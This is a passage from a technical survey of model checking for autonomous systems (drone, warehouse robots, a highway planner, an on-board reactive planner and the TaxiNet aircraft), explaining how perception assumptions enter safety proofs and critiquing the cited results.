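| F mission_start | The operator eventually permits the mission to start |
| G ¬mission_abort | The operator never aborts the mission |

The first two are partly about physics and partly about perception, because *altitude* is the number the perception software reports. An altimeter that briefly showed 0 in mid-air would violate the second. The proof still has to assume that the reported numbers are right.

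Dinh and Holvoet used assumptions of this kind to verify that the drone lands only at its landing site, flies only after receiving permission, and eventually visits every inspection point. The last property needs the assumptions about the operator, but the first doesn't, because a drone that never takes off can't land in the wrong place.

#### Real numbers or whole numbers

Dinh and Holvoet checked the drone with the model checker nuXmv, using two versions of the environment. In the first, distances and altitudes are real numbers, so the model has infinitely many states and nuXmv relies on methods that extend bounded model checking, which may miss a counterexample. In the second, they are whole numbers within fixed limits. This makes the model finite, so nuXmv can search it completely, but the model represents the world less accurately. Checking each property took only a few seconds in both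 versions.

A property can be true when distances are whole numbers but false when they are real numbers. To prove that the drone visits every point, Dinh and Holvoet assume that after some time it is never blocked, which they express by saying that its distance to the next point keeps shrinking. If that distance is a whole number, it must eventually reach 0, so the drone arrives. If it is a real number, the drone could cover half of the remaining distance at each step and never get there.

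No state ever repeats on that run. A standard bounded search can represent an infinite run only as a loop, so it would not find this one. Dinh and Holvoet report that nuXmv verified the property in both versions. Unless an assumption they omit for lack of space rules out such runs, the real-number result means only that the search found no counterexample. Requiring the distance to shrink by at least some fixed amount at each step would solve the problem.

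The printed version of this assumption also contains an error:

F G(go_to_point ∧ point_index < 3 ∧ distance′ < distance)

Here *point_index* is the number of points visited, out of three. The formula requires it to stay below 3 from some time on. Since the count never goes down, the assumption contradicts the goal, F(point_index = 3). In the whole-number version, no run can satisfy the assumption, so the guarantee would be vacuously true. The second "and" is probably a misprint for "implies".

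### Five model checkers on one drone

In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet compared five model checkers on the same drone. They left out the monitors and assumed that the monitors' outputs are always correct. The decision program is a table that assigns a set of actions, chosen from 17, to each of the 221,184 combinations of 16 variables. Before checking it, the researchers used a logic-minimisation algorithm to compress the table into one formula per action.

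Without assumptions, any combination can follow any other, which gives about 49 billion possible steps. The researchers therefore also made a simplified table with 64 combinations and 6 actions. They allowed each model checker 20 minutes per property. The times below are for properties with all their assumptions included:

| Model checker | Method | Simplified table (3 properties) | Full table (4 properties) |
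|---|---|---|---|
| ProB | Lists states one by one | 1.6 to 31.3 s | None verified |
| SPIN | Lists states one by one | 0.5 s for one property, two not verified | None verified |
| TLC | Lists states one by one | 1.1 to 1.4 s | None verified |
| Alloy | Bounded search, up to 50 steps | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 1.0 to 4.0 s |
| NuSMV | Symbolic search | About 0.01 s | 0.02 to 0.6 s |

Only NuSMV's results on the full table are complete proofs, because Alloy could miss a counterexample longer than 50 steps. The results strongly favour symbolic search for this kind of problem, where the variables can change freely and short formulas describe the actions. But SPIN failed on two properties even with 64 combinations, so the size of the table can't be the only cause of its failures. The researchers' encoding of the problem may also have mattered. They don't claim their models are optimal, and they warn against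 generalising from one case.

NuSMV's times also can't be compared directly with the satellite's 79 minutes, because NuSMV checked a compact table while AJPF executed a program with goals, plans and memory.

Dinh and Holvoet found the assumptions by trial and error. They first checked each property with no assumptions, and whenever the checker found a counterexample, they added an assumption that excluded it and checked again. Some of the resulting assumptions are demanding, such as that the communication link never fails completely. If it did, the drone couldn't notify its operator of a low battery. The procedure produces an explicit list of conditions for safe operation, and Dinh and Holvoet say it revealed failures they hadn't considered. However, it stops when the proof succeeds, whether or not the conditions are realistic, so someone still has to justify each one.

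### Three warehouse robots and a change of logic

Newer work from KU Leuven, where Dinh and Holvoet carried out the drone studies, aims to combine an agent programming language with the speed of established model checkers. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite an earlier comparison in which the same check took 65 seconds in SPIN and 9 hours in AJPF. Their language, vGOAL, extends the agent language GOAL. A translator explores everything a vGOAL program can do and writes the result as a model for another tool to check. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) had proposed checking GOAL programs through an equivalent transition system.

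The test case is a warehouse where three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. A fourth agent grants permission to enter each location, so that the robots don't collide. Picking, dropping, charging and moving can all fail.

Yang and Holvoet use two logics in place of LTL. The first is computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic in which A means "on all runs" and E means "on some run". The model checker NuSMV checks CTL properties. The second, probabilistic CTL (PCTL), can also express how likely an outcome is. For PCTL, the translator adds the probability that each action succeeds, and a tool called Storm checks the resulting model.

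The change of logic makes no difference for safety. The CTL formula AG safe means that *safe* is true in every reachable state, as G safe does in LTL. The PCTL version requires G safe with probability 1. *Safe* means that a robot's battery is charged enough and that it isn't in a forbidden location. Neither condition rules out two robots being in the same place. The model's states consist of the robots' beliefs and goals, so the proof also doesn't cover a robot that is wrong about where it is.

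The second property is that the robots can complete their tasks without any error. Yang and Holvoet treat their two versions of it as equivalent, but the CTL version is weaker:

- CTL: EG(no_error → EF done)
- PCTL: P > 0 [no_error U (no_error ∧ done)]

If every successful run passes through an error, the CTL formula can still be true because EF done allows errors on the way, but the PCTL formula is false. The CTL formula E[no_error U (no_error ∧ done)] would match the PCTL formula.

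The time required depends heavily on how many deliveries each robot has to make:

| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating the model for NuSMV | Checking in NuSMV | Checking in Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all from the same station | 1,799 | 90 s | 1.7 s | 7 s |
| 2, from both stations | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 3 min 45 s | 5 min 48 s |
| 3, from both stations | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min | 36 min |

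Between the first row and the last, the number of states grows 25-fold and the time to generate the model grows 278-fold. Generation accounts for about 94% of the total time in the last row, so a faster model checker would save little of it. Storm takes somewhat longer than NuSMV, but both properties only concern whether a probability is above 0 or equal to 1. The experiments therefore don't use PCTL's added ability to calculate how likely the robots are to fail.

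Yang and Holvoet also propose a quicker search for errors. For the largest case, it checks each robot alone, then all three together with one delivery each, for all eight combinations of pick-up stations. These 11 checks took 25 minutes in total, compared with over 7 hours for the full model. Any error found this way proves that the program is faulty, but finding none doesn't rule out errors that arise only when all three robots work through longer lists of deliveries together.

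## A highway planner at Bosch and Cariad: perfect perception built into the model

Researchers programmed the rescue robot and the warehouse robots in specialised agent languages. Carmakers write driving software in C++ and change it often, so a handwritten model would soon be out of date. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), König, Heinzemann and colleagues checked a planner that Bosch and Cariad, the Volkswagen Group's software company, were developing together. They translated its code into a model automatically.

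The planner belongs to Highway Pilot, a system that drives a car on motorways and similar roads. One program chooses the route, the behaviour planner chooses manoeuvres such as lane changes, and a third program turns each manoeuvre into acceleration and steering. König and colleagues checked only the behaviour planner. They mainly wanted to find dangerous situations earlier than test drives would, not to prove the planner correct.

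They say the checked part of the planner, which decides when to move to a faster lane, has more than 1,000 lines of code. This code is confidential, so they also wrote a mock planner of about 100 lines that reproduces the two faults they found. The run times below come from the real planner.

### From C++ code to a model

The translation takes five steps:

1. Developers add comments to the C++ code that match the planner's variables with those of the environment model. For example, a comment can link the planner's variable *agent.v* to *ego.v*, the speed of the planner's car in the environment model.
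2. A parser written for the project translates the code into K2, a simple language designed for verification.
3. A tool called Kratos2 translates the K2 program into the input language of nuXmv, the model checker that Dinh and Holvoet used for their drone.
4. The software joins the planner to the environment model in a loop. The environment model supplies a traffic scene, the planner responds, and the environment model works out the scene one second later.
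5. nuXmv searches the combined model for a violation.

The team tried shorter routes, such as translating C++ directly into nuXmv's language, but the longer route performed far better. Developers with no experience of model checking could update the comments themselves for everyday changes to the planner. When the planner needs a new kind of input, the work is much greater because someone has to extend the environment model by hand.

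### What the environment model assumes

| Aspect | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Perception | The planner receives exact information about the cars it tracks |
| Actuation | The planner's car carries out every command exactly |
| Road | Three straight lanes, with all traffic going the same way |
| Time | Each step lasts one second |
| Speed | At each step, every other car chooses a whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s² |
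| Lane changes | Other cars signal and then cross, take varying times over both, and may give up at either stage |
| Way out | The planner's car can always avoid a crash by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s² |

The planner receives its information as a set of "gaps", one for its own lane and one for each neighbouring lane. Each gap records the distance, speed and acceleration of the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind, so the planner tracks at most six cars. A special value marks a position with no car.

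nuXmv checks the invariant !blamable_crash, where the exclamation mark means "not". In the notation used for the braking car, this is G ¬blamable_crash. The invariant holds if the planner's car never overlaps with a car in front of it. A car that runs into the planner's car from behind doesn't violate it.

König and colleagues put the perception assumption into the model rather than the invariant or the formula. An engineer does the same for the braking car by deleting every state in which its detector is wrong. The highway model has no such states to delete because it cannot represent a wrong reading. To find out what happens when the sensors miss a car, an engineer would have to add a second set of variables for what the planner receives, separate from the true positions.

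The team also used nuXmv to prove properties of the environment model itself, including that the cars recorded in the gaps are always the nearest ones in their lanes and that other cars never force the planner's car into a collision. nuXmv can therefore prove that perception is correct in the model, but on a real motorway this remains an assumption.

### A hidden car brakes

nuXmv found a run on which the planner's car hits a stationary car. König and colleagues call this fault "lead vehicle occlusion". The run has seven states, and these are the speeds of the three cars that matter, in metres per second:

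| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's car | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Car directly ahead | 35 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 13 | 19 |
| Car further ahead | 35 | 35 | 31 | 23 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Both cars ahead slow down, and the planner's car brakes hard behind them, from 25 to 9 m/s in two seconds. In state 6, the car directly ahead is moving into the middle lane but is still partly in the planner's lane. It therefore counts as the car ahead, and the gap has no entry for the car beyond it.

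The car directly ahead then accelerates away, and the planner speeds up to 11 m/s as if the road were clearing. Meanwhile, the car further ahead brakes to a standstill, and the planner's car hits it. If the planner had braked at 8 m/s² for one more second, its car would have slowed to 1 m/s.

Recording two cars ahead instead of one wouldn't solve the problem. If the planner records n cars, n cars could swerve out of the lane one after another and reveal a stationary car in front of them. König and colleagues conclude that the planner has to keep enough distance to brake even in the worst case.

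The cruise control proof by Loos and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because every car in it keeps a safe gap. Suppose the follower drives at speed v, a distance d behind a leader at speed w, and the leader is a distance e behind a stationary car. The weakest emergency braking is b and the strongest is c. The follower's rule gives v²/(2b) < d + w²/(2c), and the leader's rule gives w²/(2b) < e. Since c is at least b, the two rules together give v²/(2b) < d + e, so the follower can stop before reaching the stationary car even if the leader swerves away.

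In the highway model, other drivers don't have to follow any such rule. The car ahead may drive right up to a stationary car and swerve at the last moment, as long as the planner's car could still avoid a crash by braking immediately.

### Two cars merge into one lane

König and colleagues call the other fault "double merge". It takes six states. The planner's car starts from rest in the right-hand lane and gains 2 m/s at each step:

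- In state 2, the planner decides to move into the middle lane and switches on the indicator.
- It waits for two steps before it starts to move across. According to the gaps, the middle lane is free during this time.
- A car in the left-hand lane also moves towards the middle lane. The planner's information covers only its own lane and the neighbouring one, so it includes nothing about this car.
- The planner's car moves into the middle lane just as the other car completes its own lane change, and they collide. The planner's car is then travelling at 10 m/s and the other car at 4 m/s.

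The environment model allows this collision because it guarantees a way to avoid one only if the planner's car stays in its lane. The other driver could perhaps have avoided the crash too, but König and colleagues consider the planner at least partly to blame.

This fault is easier to fix than the one involving the hidden car. The planner could cancel a lane change more readily, or the gap calculation could include cars crossing into the neighbouring lane from the one beyond it.

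### Why better sensors would not prevent these crashes

In both runs, every value the planner receives is true. The car directly ahead is accelerating away, and there is no car for the middle-lane gap to record. More accurate sensors would supply the same values, so the planner would make the same decisions. Both runs are therefore counterexamples to the claim "if perception is correct, there is no accident" for this planner.

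This conclusion depends on what counts as perception. If perception is correct only when the planner receives information about every relevant car, then it failed on both runs, and they no longer refute the claim. König and colleagues avoid this by treating the gaps as part of the planner's logic, describing the hidden car as logically rather than perceptually invisible. This seems the better choice, because engineers chose to record only one car in each direction, and better sensors would not change that. A published guarantee still needs to state where perception ends, because that boundary can determine whether a crash refutes it.

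### How long the checks took

The team ran bounded searches and unbounded ones, which can prove that no violation exists. Both are symbolic because positions in the highway model have no upper limit and the number of states is infinite. The times below are averages, many of them estimates, with the number of finished runs in brackets.

| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
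| 1 | about 1 minute (over 50) | 30 seconds (6) |
| 2 | about 1 minute (over 30) | 1 to 7 hours (over 50) |
| 3 | about 2 minutes (about 10) | 16.6 hours (2) |
| 4 | about 2 minutes (about 10) | 5.7 days (1) |
| 5 | about 5 minutes (about 10) | not reported |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes (2) | not reported |

The averages of 16.6 hours and 5.7 days include only runs that finished, so they make the method look faster than it was. With three or four other cars, unbounded searches often ran for days or weeks without finishing, particularly with earlier versions of the environment model.

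The planner also contained a fault in all of these runs, so the researchers expected each run to end with a counterexample. The times in the table, including those in the unbounded column, are how long nuXmv took to find a crash. The table doesn't show how long a proof for the real planner would take.

The team set its own limits on how long a check could practically take. A check on every proposed code change should take no more than about 2 minutes, and a nightly check about 4 hours. Before a release, five days or more might be acceptable. By these limits, a bounded search with up to four other cars is fast enough to run on every code change.

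A bounded search that keeps raising its limit never ends if the planner is correct. Once the developers have fixed every fault the search can find, someone has to decide when to stop it. Run times are also hard to predict, because a small change to the planner or the environment model can double or triple them.

It isn't clear how many other cars the model needs. Including more than two never revealed a new kind of fault, but the team was still discussing how many would cover every relevant situation on a straight three-lane road. Four or five were among the highest estimates.

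### What a proof would mean on the road

nuXmv proved !blamable_crash for the mock planner after the researchers fixed both of its faults. They report no such proof for the real planner and say it's unclear what a proof about the model would mean for a real car.

One reason is that both the translation from C++ and the environment model would have to be correct. Another is that a simplified environment can't guarantee that both proofs and counterexamples hold in the real one. Proofs carry over from an over-approximation, but only an under-approximation guarantees real counterexamples. König and colleagues prefer to over-approximate because they can test a counterexample afterwards but can't test a proof in the same way. They haven't investigated how far their model is an over-approximation.

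Its treatment of other drivers fits that aim, since it allows much more difficult lane changes than real traffic usually produces. But several other simplifications remove possible crashes. The model leaves out sensor errors, imprecise steering and braking, bends, inescapable situations, and accelerations that aren't whole numbers.

Engineers can turn some of these omissions into conditions. For example, people can understand and, at least in principle, check the condition that perception is correct and other drivers always leave a way out. But no real traffic meets the condition that other drivers accelerate only by whole numbers, so engineers would have to show that the accelerations in between make no difference.

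The one-second step raises a similar problem. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the distance between two cars changes by 20 metres, or several car lengths, between states. Unless another rule in the model prevents it, the planner's car could be behind another car in one state and past it in the next without overlapping it in either, so the invariant would miss the crash. Gu and colleagues derived a maximum step length from the speed of the obstacles, but König and colleagues do not determine how short the steps need to be.

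Even a proof for the real planner would support only the claim that it doesn't run into a car in front on a straight three-lane road, given perfect perception, perfect actuation and an available way to avoid the collision. The engineers would also have to justify the whole-number accelerations and the one-second steps.

### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample is easier to trust, because engineers can run the original software on the same traffic. The toolchain extracts where each car starts and how it moves from nuXmv's output. It then draws pictures of the scene and writes it in OpenSCENARIO 2, a standard format for traffic simulations. A simulator recreates the traffic around a car controlled by the complete driving software.

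If the car also crashes when a counterexample is replayed in simulation, the fault is in the driving software and not just in the translated model. Otherwise, the environment model or the translation probably created a false counterexample. König and colleagues confirmed all the counterexamples in their paper this way.

The replay is especially important for the hidden-car crash. The researchers say the checked code handles lane-change decisions, but in this crash the automated car accelerated when it should have braked, and they don't explain which code caused the acceleration. The replay used the complete software, so it shows that the problem isn't confined to the checked excerpt.

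The simulation takes place in an artificial world, so it can't show how often such a situation would arise on a motorway. The toolchain also can't yet trace a crash to the responsible lines of C++, so developers have to find those lines using the pictures and the replay.

nuXmv returns essentially the same counterexample until someone fixes the fault, which can be a problem if the fix takes weeks. The team found both faults in one version of the planner only because they prohibited the planner's car from changing lanes in one of the checks. They would like an option to ignore a known fault and search for a different one.

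### Neural planners and later work

The toolchain can't check most planners based on machine learning. Engineers could in principle write a neural network as C++ code and translate it like any other program, but König and colleagues considered this infeasible because the search would take too long and small numerical errors could affect the result. Even the ordinary planners they checked contained no loops or recursion, either of which could make the search much harder.

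Research on verifying controllers that contain neural networks has continued in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), which addresses both controller code and neural networks, with applications to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, two of whom worked on the Bosch and Cariad highway planner, have also combined formal models with simulation differently. They use an abstract model to generate simulation scenarios that meet chosen coverage criteria, then check formal properties on the simulated runs. In the highway study, simulation began only after the model checker had found a crash.

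In the lecture *Verification and Validation (V&V) of Autonomous Robots*, Klauck (2025), another member of the team, attributes the highway project's success to extracting the model automatically from production code and building the tools into the developers' normal environment. She also describes a Bosch project that applies statistical model checking to a robot vacuum cleaner. This method simulates many runs to estimate a probability, such as the chance that the robot gets stuck, and gives a margin of error and a limit on how likely the error is to exceed that margin. It avoids searching every state, but a very rare failure may never occur in the simulated runs unless engineers use special techniques to look for it.

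Testing can also use a planner's code without translating it into a formal model. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed the planner of Baidu Apollo, a production-grade automated driving system, to find which changes of driving situation its code allows. They combined these changes with different behaviours of other vehicles, then automatically varied the resulting scenarios to search for dangerous decisions. The tests reached 83.63% of the planner's functions and 63.22% of the decision outcomes in its code. They found more faults than the other testing methods in the comparison, but they can't show that no faults remain because they missed more than a third of the decision outcomes.

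### Checking a small model while the robot moves

König and colleagues check the planner before the car drives, so their model has to cover every traffic scene that might arise. If a robot runs the model checker on board, its model needs to cover only the scene around it. Chandler, Porr and colleagues built such a robot at the University of Glasgow and describe it in *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023). The small wheeled robot carries a laser scanner and a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with 1 GB of memory.

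The same group had previously connected the model checker SPIN to a simulated car that had to overtake in heavy traffic. SPIN checked the model in about 20 milliseconds, but compiling it first took about 3 seconds, which was too slow for a moving vehicle. The researchers therefore wrote a simpler model checker for the robot and put a fixed 15-state model directly into the robot's code. Each new scan changes only which states count as safe.

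The states represent places the robot could reach by driving straight or turning 90 degrees. *Horizon* is true in states where the robot has finished its turns and can drive straight on. *Safe* is true in states that the robot can reach without meeting an obstacle. The model checker then tests the formula

G ¬(safe ∧ horizon),

which means that no sequence of moves ends safely. As in the vacuity test for the braking car, the researchers want this formula to fail. A counterexample is a sequence of moves that does end safely, and the robot uses it as its plan.

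When the scanner detects an obstacle ahead, the robot sorts the points of the scan into rectangular areas around it and chooses one of three kinds of plan:

- If the area to the left or right is clear, the robot turns that way and drives on.
- If it has no more than half a metre of room on either side, it turns twice in the same direction and goes back the way it came.
- Otherwise, it looks for a plan in which it turns, drives some distance and turns again.

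Chandler and colleagues tested the robot in a dead end. In one trial, it took 9.22 milliseconds to update the model and find a plan to turn right, drive on and turn right again. In another, it took 10.87 milliseconds to find a plan to turn around. Scans arrive about every 200 milliseconds, so both plans were ready long before the next one. A robot that could plan only one turn at a time escaped by chance in one trial and hit a wall in the other. The two trials show that the method is fast, but they are too few to show how reliably it avoids collisions.

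The perception assumption is again part of the model. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, states that the surroundings must not move, that errors in the robot's movements must stay within a tolerance, and that scan noise must stay within known limits. The model checks areas larger than the space the robot needs, which leaves room for small errors. But if the scanner misses a thin chair leg, the area counts as empty and the plan may lead the robot into the leg. When the robot turns around, the model doesn't check the space behind it, because the robot has just come from there.

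A new scan can reveal an obstacle that the previous one missed, and the robot can then make a new plan. The highway model contains no errors of this kind, so it can't show whether a later reading would arrive in time. But the robot's model is small partly because nothing around the robot moves. On a motorway, the model would also have to include what other drivers might do, which would make it much larger. The robot only avoids obstacles and doesn't head for a destination, which Chandler and colleagues consider the main limitation of their method.

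## A taxiing aircraft: deriving what perception must get right

In the cases so far, engineers wrote the perception assumption by hand, built it into the model or, for the inspection drone, found it by trial and error. An algorithm can also compute the assumption from the rest of the system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2023). They left the network out of the model and computed which sequences of its outputs would keep the aircraft safe.

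The new method starts from what the system needs. The 2018 proposal by Păsăreanu and colleagues for the emergency braking system started instead from what a solver could prove about the network, which might not be enough to make the whole system safe.

### TaxiNet and the model of the aircraft

The network, TaxiNet, is part of an experimental Boeing system. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, and its heading must never be more than 35 degrees from the line, because the aircraft would then be difficult to manoeuvre.

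To get a finite model, the researchers divided both ranges into intervals. The smallest version has three positions (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line) and three headings (left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees). This gives nine possible true states and nine possible estimates. The controller is a table that maps each estimate to "go straight", "turn left" or "turn right". The aircraft's motion follows equally simple rules:

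- If the aircraft is heading straight and goes straight, its state doesn't change.
- If it turns from a straight heading, it moves one position to that side and is then heading that way.
- If it is heading to one side and goes straight, it moves one position to that side.
- If it turns against its current heading, it straightens out and keeps its position.
- If it turns further in the direction it is already heading, it exceeds 35 degrees. If it moves outwards from the left or right position, it leaves the taxiway.

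The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. The researchers first checked the model with perfect perception and found no violation, so any violation in this model requires a perception error.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The method relies on assume-guarantee reasoning, the formal rule behind checking components separately. Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft's motion, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the safety property. The triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that every system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. With M₁ ‖ M₂ for the two parts running together, the simplest rule is:

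⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩

So if the controller and aircraft are safe under A, and the camera and network always satisfy A, the whole system is safe.

A safe system can fail one of the two checks if A is too weak or too strong. The weakest assumption avoids both problems because M₂ satisfies it if and only if M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies P. A network that does not satisfy this assumption would therefore make the system unsafe.

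### Computing the weakest assumption for the braking car

Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer developed the original algorithm in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002). The earlier braking car example is small enough to work through by hand. The car starts 4 cells from the obstacle, and when the detector outputs "seen", the car rolls one more cell and stops. At distance 1 the car hits the obstacle whatever the detector outputs, so the model can omit the output there.

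The first step is to combine the system with the property, so that every violation leads to an error state:

| Driving, at distance | After "not seen" | After "seen" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | driving, at distance 3 | stopped |
| 3 | driving, at distance 2 | stopped |
| 2 | driving, at distance 1 | stopped |
| 1 | error (no output needed) | error (no output needed) |

The algorithm then continues as follows:

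1. Propagate the error backwards over steps that the detector can't influence. The car rolls from distance 1 into the obstacle without reading another output, so "driving, at distance 1" also becomes an error state.
2. Make the automaton deterministic, so that each sequence of outputs leads to a single state. If a sequence could lead to several states, merge them into a set, and count the set as an error if any of its members is one. The braking car needs no merging, because its starting distance is known.
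3. Add a "sink" state for any behaviour that can't occur in this system, and allow everything after it. The car's stopped state already allows everything, so this step adds nothing here.
4. Delete the error state and every transition into it.

The resulting automaton rules out only the runs on which the detector outputs "not seen" at distances 4, 3 and 2. In LTL, the weakest assumption is seen ∨ X seen ∨ X X seen. This assumption allows seven of the eight possible patterns for the first three outputs, while perfect perception allows only one. The assumption is also weaker than "no misses", because the detector may miss the obstacle at distance 2 if a false alarm has already stopped the car.

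It also allows a detector that always outputs "seen", which stops the car at distance 3 every time. The algorithm considers only safety, and Giannakopoulou and colleagues warn that a system may do nothing useful under the assumption the algorithm generates.

The merging step matters when the assumption can't refer to the car's true distance. Suppose the car may start at distance 4 or 3. After two outputs of "not seen", it is at distance 2 or 1, and since distance 1 is an error, the whole set of possible distances counts as an error. The assumption must therefore require "seen" within the first two outputs, even on runs where the car started at distance 4 and could have waited for a third. If the car could also start at distance 1, no assumption about the outputs would be enough.

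Merging can produce exponentially many sets, so in the worst case it takes more computation than any other step. In practice the results can be small. For one property of the software on NASA's experimental K9 rover, the algorithm started from 524 states and produced an assumption with 7. A developer had suspected that the software might violate this property, but the design of the other component satisfied the assumption. The team could check that component because it was ordinary software, whereas TaxiNet is much harder to check.

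For the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues changed the first numbered step so that it also propagates errors backwards over changes in the aircraft's true state, because the network observes these changes but can't block them.

### What the network may get wrong

The aircraft can reach seven of the nine true states. In each one, an estimate is acceptable if it leads the controller to a safe command. The last two columns of the table below come from multiplying the error rates in the researchers' probabilistic model, which treats position and heading errors as independent. The rates are based on 11,108 images from Boeing.

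| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of 9 | Estimate exactly right | Estimate acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | Any | 9 | 65% | 100% |
| Centre, heading left | Straight, right | 6 | 92% | over 99% |
| Centre, heading right | Straight, left | 6 | 50% | 90% |
| Left, heading straight | Straight, right | 6 | 22% | 99% |
| Left, heading left | Right | 3 | 31% | 97% |
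| Right, heading straight | Straight, left | 6 | 41% | 88% |
| Right, heading right | Left | 3 | 31% | 74% |

The assumption accepts 39 of the 63 combinations of true state and estimate, while requiring perfect perception would accept only 7. The difference is largest on the left of the taxiway. When the aircraft is on the left and heading left, TaxiNet usually reports the position as centre but nearly always reports the heading correctly. The controller then turns right, as it should. A requirement for perfect perception would count these harmless errors as failures.

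TaxiNet still doesn't satisfy the weaker requirement. When the aircraft is on the right and heading right, about a quarter of the estimates lead to a command that takes it off the taxiway or turns it too far.

The researchers also generated assumptions for finer divisions of the taxiway, always with three headings:

| Positions | Possible estimates | States in the controller and motion model | States in the assumption | Time |
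|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

These assumptions refer only to the network's estimates. They stay small, but the method's running time grows 28-fold between the last two rows, while the model grows about fourfold. The researchers suggest grouping estimates that the controller treats alike if the method becomes too slow. A model with more headings, varying speeds or other aircraft would be a harder test.

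### Using the assumption as a monitor

The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, because the network is too large and nobody has a precise model of everything the camera might see. They propose running the assumption as a monitor on the aircraft instead. The monitor checks each estimate before the controller acts on it and aborts if the estimate violates the assumption.

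For example, suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, but TaxiNet reports that it is heading left. The assumption allows this error, and the controller turns right. The aircraft is now on the right and heading right, so the next estimate must make the controller turn left. If TaxiNet reports "centre, heading straight", the monitor aborts, because going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

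The researchers used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to confirm that the model with the monitor never violates either safety property. They also calculated that the probability of the monitor aborting approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This holds for both versions of the network they tested, though the probability rises much more slowly for the more accurate one. With the error rates in the table above, the monitor would abort at the second image in about 8% of runs.

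Within the model, every estimate that the monitor rejects would have caused a violation, so these aborts aren't false alarms. But frequent aborts make the system impractical, and Păsăreanu's lecture *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that the monitor keeps the aircraft safe by preventing it from operating. The model also ends when the monitor aborts, so the proof assumes that the aircraft can then stop, or hand over to a pilot, without leaving the taxiway.

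### The monitor does not know where the aircraft is

The full assumption refers to both the true state and the estimate. For instance, it might rule out an estimate of "centre, heading straight" when the aircraft is really on the right and heading right. An onboard monitor can't apply such a rule because it has no access to the true state, which the system uses TaxiNet to estimate. Another sensor could sometimes supply the true state, but the guarantee would then depend on that sensor being correct.

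Păsăreanu and colleagues solve this by generating a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. In general, an assumption that can refer to less has to be stricter, as with the braking car whose starting distance was unknown. Here the second assumption is no stricter than the first, because the aircraft starts in a known state and each command has exactly one result. The monitor can infer the controller's commands from the sequence of estimates, and the aircraft's true state from those commands. This is why the assumption has 7 states, one for each true state the aircraft can reach.

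So the monitor relies on the model of the aircraft's motion instead of the camera. A network that always outputs "centre, heading straight", perhaps because something covers the lens, never violates the assumption. In the model, the aircraft then stays on the centre line. But a real aircraft that is 11 degrees off course also counts as heading straight. If it started on the centre line and held that heading, it would be 8 metres off the line after about 41 metres, and the monitor wouldn't have aborted.

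The motion model is therefore not an over-approximation of a real aircraft, and the proof doesn't carry over. Allowing for drift would fix this but could make the monitor useless. Suppose an aircraft already heading straight may drift one position to either side each time it goes straight. After one step from the centre, it could be on the left, in the centre or on the right. Turning left is unsafe if it is on the left, turning right is unsafe if it is on the right, and going straight is unsafe in either case because it may drift further. The monitor would therefore have to reject every estimate at the next step. The paper notes that an assumption based only on estimates can be empty in this way.

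A more detailed motion model might avoid such an extreme result, since a real aircraft drifts gradually. The researchers believe they can extend their approach to models that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, but the case study doesn't include one.

### Requirements for training and testing

The full assumption is still useful before the aircraft operates, because developers know the true state for each image in a labelled data set. The researchers extract a "local specification" for each true state, which lists the acceptable estimates. For an aircraft that is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the line and heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network must output one of the following:

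- right of the line, heading right (the correct answer)
- right of the line, heading straight
- near the centre, heading right

These requirements apply to single images, so developers can test them without a sequence of images from a moving aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that meets all of them also satisfies the full assumption. The converse is false, since the network with the covered lens satisfies the assumption but fails the local specification above. It outputs "centre, heading straight" when the aircraft is on the right and heading right, so a test with labelled images would expose the failure, although the monitor would not.

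Boeing is using the specifications to help set requirements for the network. Developers could also use them in training, by penalising only the unacceptable estimates, which might produce a better network. The researchers leave that experiment to future work.

The local specifications still depend on the simple motion model. They accept "centre, heading straight" when the aircraft is on the right and heading straight, because in the model going straight keeps it there. A real aircraft 7 metres to the right of the line and 11 degrees off course towards the edge would reach the 8-metre limit in about 5 metres. Engineers would need to derive the specifications from a motion model that includes such drift before using them to approve a network. Passing tests on labelled images would also not prove that the network meets the specifications on every image.

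### Other ways to include vision in a proof

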